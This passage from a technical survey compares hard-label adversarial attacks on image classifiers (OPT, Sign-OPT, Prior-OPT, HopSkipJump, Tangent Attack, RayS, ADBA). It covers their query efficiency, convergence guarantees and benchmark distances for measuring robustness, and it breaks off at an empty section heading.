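The distances must also be much more precise than the final answer needs to be. Dividing by 0.005 multiplies any error by 200, so an error of 0.001 in the difference between two distances shifts the estimated slope by 0.2, about a tenth of its true value in the linear example. Measuring each distance to within 0.00001 would reduce the shift to 0.002 but require 14 queries per distance instead of seven. Twenty directions would then require 280 queries per update, not counting those for the step size.

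In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) still minimise the same ray distance, and they too attribute the many queries that finite differences need to repeated bisection. They add momentum, so that each update also uses earlier ones. *Sign-OPT* (2019) had reduced the number of queries more by checking only whether a change of direction shortens the distance, which takes one query.

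### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Cheng and colleagues present OPT as the first label-only attack with a guaranteed rate of convergence. Their theorem assumes that g has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, meaning that, for some constant L, the gradient never changes by more than L times the change in θ. If β and the measurement errors are small enough, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run, falls to δ² within a number of updates proportional to d/δ², where d is the number of input values. If g is not smooth but its slope is limited, they state a weaker bound proportional to d²/δ³.

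The theorem guarantees a small gradient, which is weaker than guaranteeing a short distance. The search may stop at a local minimum, and the bound on the number of updates does not limit how much shorter the best perturbation could be. A small gradient is also meaningful only if the length of θ is fixed, because doubling θ halves the gradient without changing the ray's direction.

Experiments confirm that the starting direction matters. *BOSH* (2019) describes runs of Sign-OPT on one MNIST image from about 400 random starting directions. The final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, so an unlucky start could increase that image's measured robustness by 14%. The Boundary Attack gave more consistent distances in a much smaller test by Brendel and colleagues, where ten runs on one image ended at two different perturbations of similar length.

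### Where the ray distance jumps

Cheng and colleagues say that g is "usually continuous" and illustrate this with three classifiers that take two input values. In one, the label changes at a circle around the origin. Every ray from a point inside the circle crosses it exactly once, and the crossing point moves smoothly as the ray turns.

The result is different if x is outside the circle and the label changes inside it. Let the label change within a disc of radius 3 whose centre is 5 away from x, and nowhere else. For a ray at an angle φ to the line through the centre, the distance is

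g = 5 cos φ − √(9 − 25 sin² φ)

as long as the ray meets the disc.

| Angle φ | Ray distance |
|---|---|
| 0° | 2 |
| 30° | 2.67 |
| 36° | 3.44 |
| 36.87° | 4 |
| above 36.87° | infinite |

At 36.87 degrees, where sin φ is 3/5, the ray is tangent to the disc. Turning it any further makes it miss, and g jumps from 4 to infinity. As the ray approaches this angle, n·v in the gradient formula approaches zero, so the gradient grows without limit.

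In their introduction, Cheng and colleagues write that OPT can converge as long as the boundary is smooth. That is not enough, because the boundary here is a smooth circle and g still has an infinite jump. The theorem avoids this error by assuming that g is smooth.

Ma and colleagues consider the requirement that n·v be nonzero weak, and say that it generally holds unless someone constructs a function to violate it. That is reasonable for a single direction, since a randomly chosen ray is almost never exactly tangent to the decision boundary. But a search turns its ray many times and may pass from one side of a tangent to the other. Ma and colleagues describe a targeted search in which, after a small turn, the ray still reaches the target class in the network under test but misses it in a second network that they use as a guide, so the ray distance in the second network becomes infinite.

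Jumps in g can also keep the search from finding the shortest perturbation. Suppose the label changes in the disc and also beyond a flat boundary, whose nearest point is 6 from x in a direction at right angles to the line from x to the disc's centre. A search that starts at 60 degrees from that line misses the disc and meets the flat boundary at a distance of 6.93. The slope of g there depends only on the flat boundary, so the search turns away from the disc to shorten the distance. It ends at 90 degrees with a distance of 6, three times the true minimum of 2.

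### Why bisection can miss the first crossing

Bisection assumes that the label changes only once between the two ends of the interval. If it changes more than once, bisection still finds a crossing, but perhaps not the nearest one. Suppose the label in the disc example also changes beyond a flat boundary 12 away, behind the disc. Along the line through the centre, the label then changes at 2, changes back at 8 and changes again at 12. A tester who finds a new label at 20 and bisects from there tests 10 first. That point has the original label, so the tester discards everything closer and ends at 12. Bisection on the radius of a ball, as verifiers use it, doesn't have this weakness.

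OPT's equal steps reduce the risk of missing the disc on the first ray, but only if they are short enough. At 36 degrees the ray is inside the disc between 3.44 and 4.65, so steps of 3 test the points at 3 and 6 and miss it. Shorter steps require more queries, and any step length can still miss the disc on some rays, since a ray close to the tangent can cross an arbitrarily thin slice of it.

The local version is more likely to miss a nearer boundary, because it starts near the previous distance. At 40 degrees the ray misses the disc and meets the flat boundary at 15.66. If the direction then turns to 36 degrees, the ray hits the disc and the true distance drops to 3.44. But OPT starts at 15.66, moves inwards by 1% at a time, finds the original label at 14.74 and reports the flat boundary at 14.83. The measured distance changes smoothly while g jumps, so smooth measurements are poor evidence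 that g is continuous. The reported distance is still a valid upper bound on the minimum distance.

### Distances and queries on image networks

Cheng and colleagues compared OPT with the Boundary Attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had the same architecture as Carlini and Wagner's, and the ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 76.15%. All three attacks changed the label of every image. The table gives the average ℓ2 distances for untargeted changes, with the average number of queries in brackets. Cheng and colleagues stopped the label-only attacks at different points to show how the distance falls with more queries.

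| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, shorter run | 1.122 (60,293) | 0.158 (123,879) | 5.98 (123,407) |
| Boundary Attack, longer run | 1.109 (143,357) | 0.150 (220,144) | 3.77 (260,797) |
| OPT, short run | 1.188 (22,940) | 0.205 (40,941) | 6.98 (71,100) |
| OPT, medium run | 1.049 (51,683) | 0.163 (77,327) | 4.71 (127,086) |
| OPT, long run | 1.011 (126,486) | 0.145 (133,662) | 3.11 (237,342) |
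| Carlini–Wagner, with gradients | 0.992 | 0.101 | 1.94 |

OPT's longest runs found shorter perturbations than the Boundary Attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with fewer queries. Cheng and colleagues report that OPT needs three to four times fewer queries. The table shows a reduction close to that only on MNIST, where OPT's medium run found shorter perturbations than the Boundary Attack's longer run with 2.8 times fewer queries. OPT found shorter perturbations with 1.6 times fewer queries on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 times fewer on ImageNet, where its perturbations were 18% shorter.

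For targeted changes, OPT did better on MNIST, reaching a distance of 1.85 with 46,248 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 192,018 to reach 1.87. The Boundary Attack did better on CIFAR-10, reaching 0.221 after 140,572 queries, compared with 0.237 for OPT after 141,437. OPT's longest run on CIFAR-10 used 186,753 queries and still reached only 0.230.

The label-only distances measure robustness much better on small images than on large ones. OPT's best average distance for untargeted attacks was 2% above Carlini–Wagner's on MNIST, 43% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet. Cheng and colleagues call the black-box results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 slightly worse than Carlini–Wagner's, which understates the gap on CIFAR-10. They attribute the ImageNet gap to their limit on queries, and the distances were still falling quickly when they stopped the search. Carlini–Wagner's distances are also upper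 bounds on the smallest perturbation, so OPT's may overestimate it by more than these percentages.

Brendel and colleagues found the Boundary Attack competitive with Carlini–Wagner, but in Cheng and colleagues' table it is clearly worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to Brendel's team running Carlini–Wagner with a single constant c instead of searching for the best one. Brendel and colleagues report only that they used the original program with its default settings. The number of queries is another likely reason, at least on ImageNet, where Brendel's team ran the attack for 1.2 million queries and Cheng's team stopped it at about 261,000.

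OPT outperformed random walks along the boundary, but later methods that follow the boundary, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, estimate its gradient instead of moving at random. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that earlier ray searches had not surpassed these methods in query efficiency and had therefore attracted less research.

### Boosted decision trees

OPT needs only labels, so it can also measure the robustness of classifiers that have no useful gradient. Cheng and colleagues tested it on gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Each tree compares single input values with fixed thresholds, so the total score changes only when an input value crosses a threshold. Even a tester with full access to the trees would therefore have no gradient to use.

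On MNIST, the boosted trees had an accuracy of 98.09%, and OPT found label-changing perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 0.611 after 5,125 queries and 0.551 after 32,230. The neural network had an accuracy of 99.5% and an average perturbation length of 1.011. The trees appear to be only about half as robust as the network, although both averages are upper bounds. The order would reverse only if OPT had overestimated the network's average distance by more than 80% and Carlini–Wagner had made nearly the same error.

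The second test used HIGGS, a two-class dataset from particle physics. The average distance fell from 0.346 after 4,229 queries to 0.170 after 29,598. It was still falling, so the minimum may be well below 0.170. Cheng and colleagues ran no other attack on the trees, so there is no other result to check this figure against.

Cheng and colleagues also plot g for a boosted-tree classifier with two inputs and find it continuous. For trees in general, g can be discontinuous, because their boundaries are made of flat pieces with corners. For example, if x is at the origin and the label changes wherever x₁ is at least 4, and also wherever x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ is at most 1, then g jumps from 2.24 to 4.47 as the ray moves from just below the corner at (2, 1) to just above it, where it misses the nearer piece of boundary and continues to x₁ = 4. *BOSH* shows a boosted-tree boundary with many local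 minima, so the distances OPT found for trees could fall further with other starting directions.

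## From 2019: comparing two directions with a single query

OPT uses most of its queries to measure ray distances by bisection. *Sign-OPT* (2019) keeps the same objective but checks only whether each nearby direction has a shorter ray distance than the current one, using one query per direction.

### The single-query test

Let θ be the current direction and g(θ) its ray distance. To test a nearby direction θ + εu, where u is a random vector and ε a small number, the tester moves a distance g(θ) along the new ray and queries that point. If the label there differs from the original, the new ray has already crossed the boundary, so its distance is shorter. If the label is the same, the tester assumes the new distance is longer.

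In the linear example with a margin of 10 and weights (3, 4), the distance along (0, −1) is 2.5. Turning the ray to (−0.005, −1) shortens it to 2.4907. A single query at a distance of 2.5 along the new ray returns a different label, which is enough to show that the turn helped. OPT needed seven queries to measure the reduction.

The query is conclusive only when it returns a changed label. Suppose again that the label changes inside a disc of radius 3 whose centre is 5 from x, and also beyond a flat boundary parallel to the line from x to the disc's centre and 6 away from it. At 37 degrees from that line, the ray misses the disc and meets the flat boundary at 9.97. At 36.5 degrees, it enters the disc at 3.63, leaves it, and meets the flat boundary at 10.09. A query at 9.97 along the second ray returns the original label, so the tester concludes that the distance to the first label change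 has grown, although it has fallen by almost two thirds.

With q random vectors, the estimate of the gradient is

estimate = sum over i of sign(g(θ + εuᵢ) − g(θ)) · uᵢ

The sum adds the vectors that lengthen the distance and subtracts those that shorten it. The search then moves θ against the sum, chooses the step size by the same line search as OPT, and runs one bisection to measure the new distance. *Sign-OPT* uses 200 vectors per estimate and starts from the best of 100 random directions.

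### What the sign discards

The sign shows whether a turn helps but not by how much. Suppose g rises by 0.1 per unit along one direction and by 1 per unit along a perpendicular one. Measuring both slopes gives the gradient (0.1, 1), but using only their signs gives (1, 1), which points 39 degrees away because it weights both directions equally.

The signs also don't show the gradient's length. Close to a minimum, where every small turn lengthens the ray, all the signs are +1 and the estimate is the sum of the random vectors. The method relies on the line search to reject a step in such a direction.

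*Sign-OPT* also tried to get more out of the same labels with a variant called SVM-OPT, which finds the shortest vector that agrees with every observed sign by a fixed margin. This is the problem that a support vector machine solves. The two variants performed almost identically, as expected. If the random vectors have unit length and are at right angles to one another, the shortest such vector is exactly the sum that Sign-OPT computes, and two hundred random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

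### How close the estimate is to the gradient

Ma and colleagues worked out the expected cosine of the angle between Sign-OPT's estimate and the true gradient. They assumed the q vectors have unit length and are at right angles to each other, and that ε is small enough for g to be nearly linear over the change in direction.

The derivation is short. A random unit vector in d dimensions has a cosine with the gradient whose average size, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πd)). The observed sign flips each vector that points the wrong way, so all q contributions are positive and add up to q√(2/(πd)). The summed vector has length √q, and dividing by it gives

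expected cosine ≈ √(2q/(πd))

The exact formula uses gamma functions, but for images it differs from this approximation by less than 0.01%. With q = 200, the cosine is 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), which is an angle of 78 degrees. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph (d = 150,528), it is 0.03, or more than 88 degrees.

The formula given by Ma and colleagues suggests that using only the sign loses less accuracy than the significant sacrifice they describe. Measuring all q slopes exactly would give the projection of the gradient onto the q vectors, whose cosine with the gradient is typically √(q/d), or 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for ImageNet. The sign keeps 80% of that. Sign-OPT can make up the difference by testing 57% more directions at one query each, while OPT needs at least seven queries per direction. The estimate aligns poorly with the gradient mainly because it uses only 200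 directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

For a smooth function, the progress possible in one update is proportional to the squared cosine, and therefore to q. Doubling q doubles both the progress and the number of queries per update, so the progress per query hardly changes. *Sign-OPT* found that q did not affect the search's final distance. The dimension matters far more, because at equal q an update on an ImageNet photograph makes about a fiftieth of the relative progress of one on a CIFAR-10 image.

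### The convergence theorem

*Sign-OPT* proves a bound on the expected length of the gradient after T updates. It assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient is never longer than some limit σ, and that the errors in the gradient estimates have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Up to constant factors, the bound is

√d/√T + d/√q

(The proof in the appendix ends with d/T for the first term.) More updates shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. With q = 200 on CIFAR-10, d/√q is 217, and the proof multiplies this term by σ, the limit on the gradient's length that the theorem assumes at the outset. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the gradient is shorter than a bound more than 200 times that limit. The second term drops below σ only when q exceeds d², about 9.4 million queries per update. The support for Sign-OPT therefore comes from its experiments. OPT's theorem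 is stronger, because its bound on the gradient can be made arbitrarily small.

### Savings over the 2018 method

*Sign-OPT* tested 100 images from each collection on the networks that Cheng and colleagues had used for OPT. The table gives ℓ2 distances for untargeted changes. The paper labels these distances averages, but its text says it mainly uses medians, and the published success rates are consistent with medians.

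| Attack | MNIST, 4,000 queries | MNIST, 14,000 | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | CIFAR-10, 12,000 | ImageNet, 30,000 | ImageNet, 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4.24 | 2.13 | 3.12 | 0.78 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 3.65 | 1.76 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

The paper claims that Sign-OPT needs five to ten times fewer queries. The table is consistent with this but shows only minimum savings, because Sign-OPT's first result on each dataset is already better than OPT's last. That first result took 3.5 times fewer queries on MNIST, 3 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 times fewer on ImageNet. For targeted changes on MNIST, Sign-OPT needed about 12,000 queries to reach the Carlini–Wagner attack's average distance of 1.51, while the other label-only attacks needed more than 120,000.

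The comparison with gradient attacks is less reliable. The paper gives Carlini–Wagner distances of 0.88 on MNIST, 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 1.51 on ImageNet, so a method that uses only labels appears to beat one with full access to the model on two of the three datasets. But Cheng and colleagues had reported an average Carlini–Wagner distance of 0.101 on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture. Different images could explain some of the gap, but the 2019 figure is about 2.5 times as large, so I suspect that paper's run of the gradient attack was weak.

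### Borrowing a gradient from another network

Random directions are poor guesses at the gradient of g in high dimensions. Ma and colleagues get a better guess from a surrogate, a second network that does the same task and whose weights the tester knows. They use the surrogate's own gradient of g, which they call a transfer-based prior, because networks trained on similar data often have similar gradients.

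Bisection produces a value of g but nothing to differentiate. Ma and colleagues therefore use a different function, the surrogate's score margin at a distance λ along the ray:

h(θ, λ) = margin of the surrogate at x + λθ/‖θ‖

They bisect on the surrogate to find its ray distance λ₀, then differentiate h with respect to θ while holding λ₀ fixed. This gradient is proportional to the gradient of g for the surrogate. If the linear classifier is the surrogate and θ is (0, −1), the gradient of h is (7.5, 0), four times the gradient of g from the previous section. The choice of λ₀ matters on a curved boundary because any other distance would give a point off the boundary, where the gradient of the margin may point in another direction.

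In a targeted search, the ray may not reach the target class on the surrogate. Ma and colleagues then substitute the class that the surrogate assigns to a point on the ray slightly beyond where the tested network reaches the target.

### Giving a poor prior little weight

The best estimate one can build from a set of vectors is the projection of the true gradient onto the subspace they span. Ma and colleagues put the priors first, add random vectors to reach a total of 200, and convert the set into perpendicular unit vectors. The projection is the sum of these unit vectors, each multiplied by the slope of g along it. Measuring every slope would again take far too many queries, so they propose two approximations.

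Prior-Sign-OPT uses only the sign of each slope, for priors and random vectors alike, so even an excellent prior gets the same weight as each of the 199 random vectors. If the prior were exactly the true gradient, the estimate's cosine with that gradient would be 1/√200, or about 0.07, which on CIFAR-10 is worse than using no prior.

Prior-OPT adds up the random vectors by sign, as before, into a single vector. It then measures the slope of g along this vector and along each prior by bisection, and uses the slopes as weights. A useless prior therefore gets a weight near zero, while a prior that points the wrong way gets a negative weight and still contributes.

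The next table applies the formulas to one prior and q = 200. The first column is the cosine between the prior and the true gradient. Sign-OPT's own cosine is 0.20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.03 for ImageNet.

| Prior's cosine | CIFAR-10, Prior-Sign-OPT | CIFAR-10, Prior-OPT | ImageNet, Prior-Sign-OPT | ImageNet, Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
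| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

A prior with a cosine of only 0.1 hardly matters on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it more than triples Prior-OPT's accuracy.

Ma and colleagues show that a single prior improves Prior-OPT's estimate if the prior's cosine exceeds about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on ImageNet. This condition leaves out the queries used for the bisections. If each bisection takes 20 queries, one prior adds 40 queries per update, which Sign-OPT could use to test 40 more random directions. With the same number of queries for both methods, the prior needs a cosine of about 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.013 on ImageNet.

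The random vectors remain necessary. When Ma and colleagues ran targeted searches on the image classifier GC ViT using only a prior from ResNet-50, the average distance stayed at about 53 from 2,000 queries to 20,000. Sign-OPT, with random vectors and no prior, reached 13.2, and Prior-OPT, with both, reached 12.9.

### Methods that move along the boundary

HopSkipJump, also from 2019, keeps a point on the boundary instead of a direction. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes its cycle. The attack queries many points around the current boundary point and uses their labels to estimate the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It then jumps along the normal into the region with the new label and bisects along the line back to x to find a closer boundary point.

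Sign-OPT estimates the gradient of g, which is a rescaled version of the normal's component perpendicular to the ray. The two estimates therefore contain nearly the same information, and both come from queries near the same boundary point that each return one label. The methods differ more in what they do next.

In the linear example, let the boundary point be (0, −2.5) and the jump have length 1. With the exact normal, HopSkipJump jumps to (−0.6, −3.3), and bisection towards x ends at (−0.4, −2.2), a distance of 2.24 from x. Ma, Guo and colleagues noticed that a jump of the same length in another direction could lead to a boundary point closer to x. Their Tangent Attack draws a half-sphere of radius 1 around the boundary point, on the far side of the boundary, and jumps to the point where a line from x is tangent to it. This line meets the boundary at a distance of 2.06 from x, much closer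 to the minimum of 2.

In more than two dimensions there are infinitely many tangent lines. Ma, Guo and colleagues prove that, for a flat boundary, the best one lies in the plane containing x, the boundary point and the normal, and give a formula for it that needs no extra queries. If the boundary curves upwards into the half-sphere, the tangent line may no longer be best. A generalised version replaces the half-sphere with a narrower half-ellipsoid of the same height. The formulas use the estimated normal in place of the true one, but on large images the two may be almost perpendicular.

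### The 2025 comparison

Ma and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on eight networks. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance after 10,000 queries for untargeted changes on four of these networks. ResNet-101 and Inception-v4 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. ViT and Swin are transformers, which split the image into patches and relate them to one another. The single surrogate for Inception-v4 was Inception-ResNet-v2. For the other three networks it was ResNet-50, which is also convolutional. The second surrogate for ViT and Swin was ConViT, a transformer.

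| Method | ResNet-101 | Inception-v4 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 5.16 | 11.65 | 5.64 | 10.64 |
| Tangent Attack | 5.24 | 11.69 | 5.67 | 10.51 |
| Sign-OPT | 4.75 | 8.79 | 4.57 | 9.90 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, one surrogate | 3.02 | 5.84 | 4.85 | 9.25 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 2.16 | 4.03 | 5.20 | 9.63 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, two surrogates | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 6.33 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 1.98 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.90 |

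Among the methods without a surrogate, Sign-OPT ended with shorter distances than HopSkipJump on all eight networks, but HopSkipJump's were usually shorter at first. On ViT, HopSkipJump's average was 19.4 after 2,000 queries and Sign-OPT's was 25.3. By 5,000 queries, Sign-OPT's average had fallen to 8.6, compared with 9.0 for HopSkipJump. Averaged over the whole run, HopSkipJump had the shorter distances on five of the eight networks. *Sign-OPT* had already reported the same pattern on smaller images and attributed it to the larger variance of HopSkipJump's estimates. HopSkipJump is therefore the better choice for a test with a few thousand queries, and Sign-OPT for one with 10,000.

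The Tangent Attack's better geometry made little difference in these untargeted searches. It helped more with targeted changes, where the search starts much farther away. On ViT, the attack reached a distance of 36.5 after 2,000 queries, compared with 44.9 for HopSkipJump and 41.9 for Sign-OPT. By 20,000 queries, all three were between 8.3 and 8.9, with Sign-OPT slightly ahead.

The surrogates helped most when they resembled the tested network. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, Prior-OPT more than halved Sign-OPT's distance on ResNet-101 but did worse than Sign-OPT on ViT. Sign-OPT had reached Prior-OPT's final ViT distance after roughly 8,600 queries, so the poor prior wasted about 14% of the query budget, close to what the extra bisections would use. A poor prior thus does little harm to the estimate, but weighing it still uses queries. With ConViT as the only surrogate, Prior-OPT's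 distance on ViT fell to 3.75.

The starting direction also affected the results. When Ma and colleagues started Prior-Sign-OPT from a direction found by running PGD on ConViT, it reached 3.17 on ViT, lower than Prior-OPT with two surrogates and an ordinary start. For targeted changes, Prior-OPT generally did better below 5,000 queries and Prior-Sign-OPT did better above that. In ℓ∞ the priors helped much less reliably. Ma and colleagues write that both methods surpass Sign-OPT there, but on ViT the average was 0.064 for Sign-OPT, 0.065 for Prior-Sign-OPT with two surrogates and 0.106 for Prior-OPT with two.

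Ma and colleagues published their CIFAR-10 results as curves. They rank Prior-Sign-OPT first on undefended networks, together with SQBA, an earlier method that also uses a surrogate, and say their approach still needs improvement there. One possible reason, based on the cosine formulas, is that random directions already work fairly well in 3,072 dimensions, so a prior adds less. For adversarially trained networks, they used adversarially trained surrogates, and Prior-OPT with two of these surrogates did best on both collections.

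These comparisons count only queries to the tested network. Prior-OPT also runs the surrogates, and on ResNet-101 it took 342 seconds per image for 10,000 queries, compared with 112 seconds for Sign-OPT. The time may matter more than the number of queries to someone measuring a network on their own computer.

The results also show that a distance found from labels alone can be far larger than the true minimum. Ma and colleagues tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, after turning it into a classifier with 1,000 classes. After 10,000 queries, the average distance was 35.7 with Sign-OPT and 5.7 with Prior-OPT using five surrogates. Sign-OPT alone therefore overstated CLIP's robustness at least sixfold.

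The choice of attack can even change which of two networks appears more robust. By Sign-OPT's distances, ViT is slightly less robust than ResNet-101, with 4.57 for ViT and 4.75 for ResNet-101. Prior-OPT with two surrogates finds distances of 3.61 for ViT and 1.98 for ResNet-101, so ViT appears much more robust. The second ranking is also uncertain, because ResNet-101's surrogates may have suited it better than ViT's did.

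## From 2020: searching over directions made only of plus and minus signs

For ℓ∞ distance, a tester can limit the search to directions in which each entry is +1 or −1. There are finitely many of these, whereas Sign-OPT adjusts its direction in small steps and can end at any of infinitely many.

### Why signs suit the ℓ∞ norm

Changing every coordinate by the same amount gives a perturbation with the same ℓ∞ norm as changing only one by that amount. If the boundary is flat, every coordinate should therefore move by the full amount in whichever direction lowers the margin, which leaves only the signs to choose.

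The linear example with a margin of 10 and weights (3, 4) has four sign directions. Along (−1, −1), the ray distance is 10/7, which is the minimum ℓ∞ distance to the boundary. Along (1, −1), the margin falls by 1 per unit, so the distance is 10. Along the other two directions, the margin rises, so the rays never reach the boundary.

If the boundary is curved, the nearest point on it may not lie in a sign direction. Suppose x is at the origin and the label changes only inside a disc of radius 0.5 centred at (2, 0). The ℓ∞ distance is 1.5, but all four diagonal rays miss the disc, so a search over signs would find no label change. Chen and Gu justify the restriction empirically, noting that the fast gradient sign method always produces perturbations in sign directions and that an earlier study found PGD mostly does too.

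The restriction still leaves 2^d directions, or about 10^925 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the order of the search matters.

### RayS: flipping blocks of signs

Chen and Gu's RayS starts with a direction of all +1s. It flips the signs of one block of consecutive entries at a time and keeps each flip that shortens the ray distance. The first block is the whole vector, followed by its halves, its quarters and so on, down to single entries. RayS tries large blocks first because gradients at neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so neighbouring pixels often need the same sign.

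RayS first queries each candidate direction once, at the shortest radius found so far. If the label there is still the original, RayS discards the candidate. Otherwise it bisects to find the new, shorter radius. Like Sign-OPT's single-query test, this check can wrongly reject a ray that crosses the boundary at a shorter radius but returns to the original class before the queried point.

A classifier with four inputs, a margin of 3 at x and weights (3, 4, −1, 2) illustrates the whole procedure. The minimum ℓ∞ distance is 3/(3 + 4 + 1 + 2) = 0.3, along (−1, −1, +1, −1). RayS starts with an infinite radius, but this trace starts at 1 because, when input values lie between 0 and 1, a radius of 1 already pushes every value to its limit.

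| Entries flipped | Candidate | Query radius | Margin there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | (−, −, −, −) | 1 | −5 | Bisect to 0.375 |
| 1 and 2 | (+, +, −, −) | 0.375 | 5.25 | Discard |
| 3 and 4 | (−, −, +, +) | 0.375 | 0.75 | Discard |
| 1 | (+, −, −, −) | 0.375 | 2.25 | Discard |
| 2 | (−, +, −, −) | 0.375 | 3 | Discard |
| 3 | (−, −, +, −) | 0.375 | −0.75 | Bisect to 0.3 |
| 4 | (−, −, +, +) | 0.3 | 1.2 | Discard |

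The tester sees only whether the label changed, not the margin. The seven checks take seven queries, and the two bisections take another 19 to reach a precision of 0.001. Bisecting for every candidate would have taken about 70 queries.

After the first flip, entry 3 had the wrong sign. Flipping it together with entry 4 did not help, because entry 4 already had the right sign and had more weight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* calls this gain cancellation. RayS could correct entry 3 only when it began flipping entries one at a time.

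If the boundary is flat, whether flipping a sign helps doesn't depend on the other signs, so one pass over the individual entries finds the best direction. For other boundaries, Chen and Gu prove only that the search, given enough queries, ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. On ImageNet the search rarely gets that far, because working down to individual entries takes more than 400,000 checks. After 10,000 checks, the blocks still contain about 18 entries each.

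### Distances that exposed weak defences

Chen and Gu allowed each label-only method 10,000 queries per image to change ResNet-50's label with a perturbation of ℓ∞ size at most 0.05. RayS succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Sign-OPT on 36.0%, HopSkipJump on 19.9% and OPT on 14.2%. The other methods were designed mainly for ℓ2, so the gap partly reflects the choice of norm. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.031, HopSkipJump succeeded almost as often as RayS (99.7% and 99.8%), but it needed 1,022 queries on average, compared with 793 for RayS.

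The next table, which matters more for measuring robustness, covers five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist perturbations. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, and the last three methods were newer. Chen and Gu used 1,000 images, a perturbation limit of 0.031 for the accuracies, and up to 40,000 queries per image for RayS.

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under RayS | Mean ℓ∞ distance found by RayS |
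|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 54.0% | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 57.3% | 0.040 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 42.5% | 0.029 |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 44.5% | 0.030 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 46.9% | 0.031 |

The three newer methods looked best when tested with PGD, but RayS found working perturbations for so many more images that these methods ranked below the two older ones. Chen and Gu attribute this partly to PGD following a loss, which can be a poor measure of how close a point is to the boundary, while RayS compares distances directly. PGD was still slightly stronger on the first two networks, so RayS does not replace it.

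The distances also depend heavily on the search method. For the network with standard adversarial training, the mean distance was 0.060 with HopSkipJump and 0.202 with Sign-OPT, the latter more than five times the mean distance with RayS.

### ADBA: ranking two directions at a shared radius

Bisection took 19 of the 26 queries in the four-input example. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of those queries by ranking directions without measuring their distances. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then queries both at the current radius. If only one candidate changes the label, it has the shorter distance and becomes the current direction. If neither does, the current direction stays. If both do, ADBA tries other radii, halving the interval until it finds one at which only one candidate changes the label.

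In the four-input example, ADBA also starts with all +1s and a radius of 1. Flipping the first two entries changes the label and flipping the last two does not, so it adopts (−, −, +, +). Flipping either entry 1 or 2 then restores the original label. Flipping either entry 3 or 4 leaves the label changed at radius 1, but at radius 0.5 only flipping entry 4 keeps it changed. ADBA therefore adopts (−, −, +, −), the best direction, after eight queries.

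The recorded radius is then 0.5, although the distance is 0.3. Finding the distance takes a bisection of nine more queries, for a total of 17. The loose radius can also cause the search to replace this direction with a worse one, because a later candidate with a distance of 0.4 would pass the check at 0.5. Wang and colleagues accept this risk because also comparing the winner with the current direction would double the queries for little gain.

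They calculate that separating two candidates takes four queries on average. Suppose the two distances are independent and follow the same distribution, with a fraction a of it below the chosen radius. The radius separates the candidates with probability 2a(1 − a), which reaches its maximum of ½ when the radius is the median. Separating them then takes two attempts on average, and each attempt uses two queries.

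Most candidates are only slightly better than the current direction, so their median radius is above the midpoint of the interval. A variant called ADBA-md therefore uses an estimate of the median instead of the midpoint. With the published formula, the first radius after both candidates pass is about 73% of the current one instead of half.

The following table gives the mean number of queries needed to reach an ℓ∞ size of 0.05 on ImageNet, with medians in brackets. All three methods succeeded for at least 98.8% of 1,000 images on every network.

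| Network | RayS | ADBA | ADBA-md |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 470 (295) | 237 (119) | 198 (115) |
| ResNet-50 | 1,244 (721) | 794 (332) | 686 (273) |
| Inception-V3 | 672 (339) | 449 (149) | 377 (148) |
| ViT-B32 | 1,005 (414) | 694 (202) | 629 (188) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 670 (321) | 361 (132) | 311 (132) |

Wang and colleagues also tested DenseNet-161, but the mean and median they report for RayS on that network are identical to those for HopSkipJump on Inception-V3, which looks like a copying error.

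RayS needed 1.6 to 2.4 times as many queries as ADBA-md. Wang and colleagues expected a factor of about 2.5, because a comparison takes four queries and a bisection takes ten. But RayS bisects only for candidates that pass its check, and rejecting two candidates takes two queries in either method, so ADBA saves queries only on the candidates that pass.

### Why flipping signs resembles following a gradient

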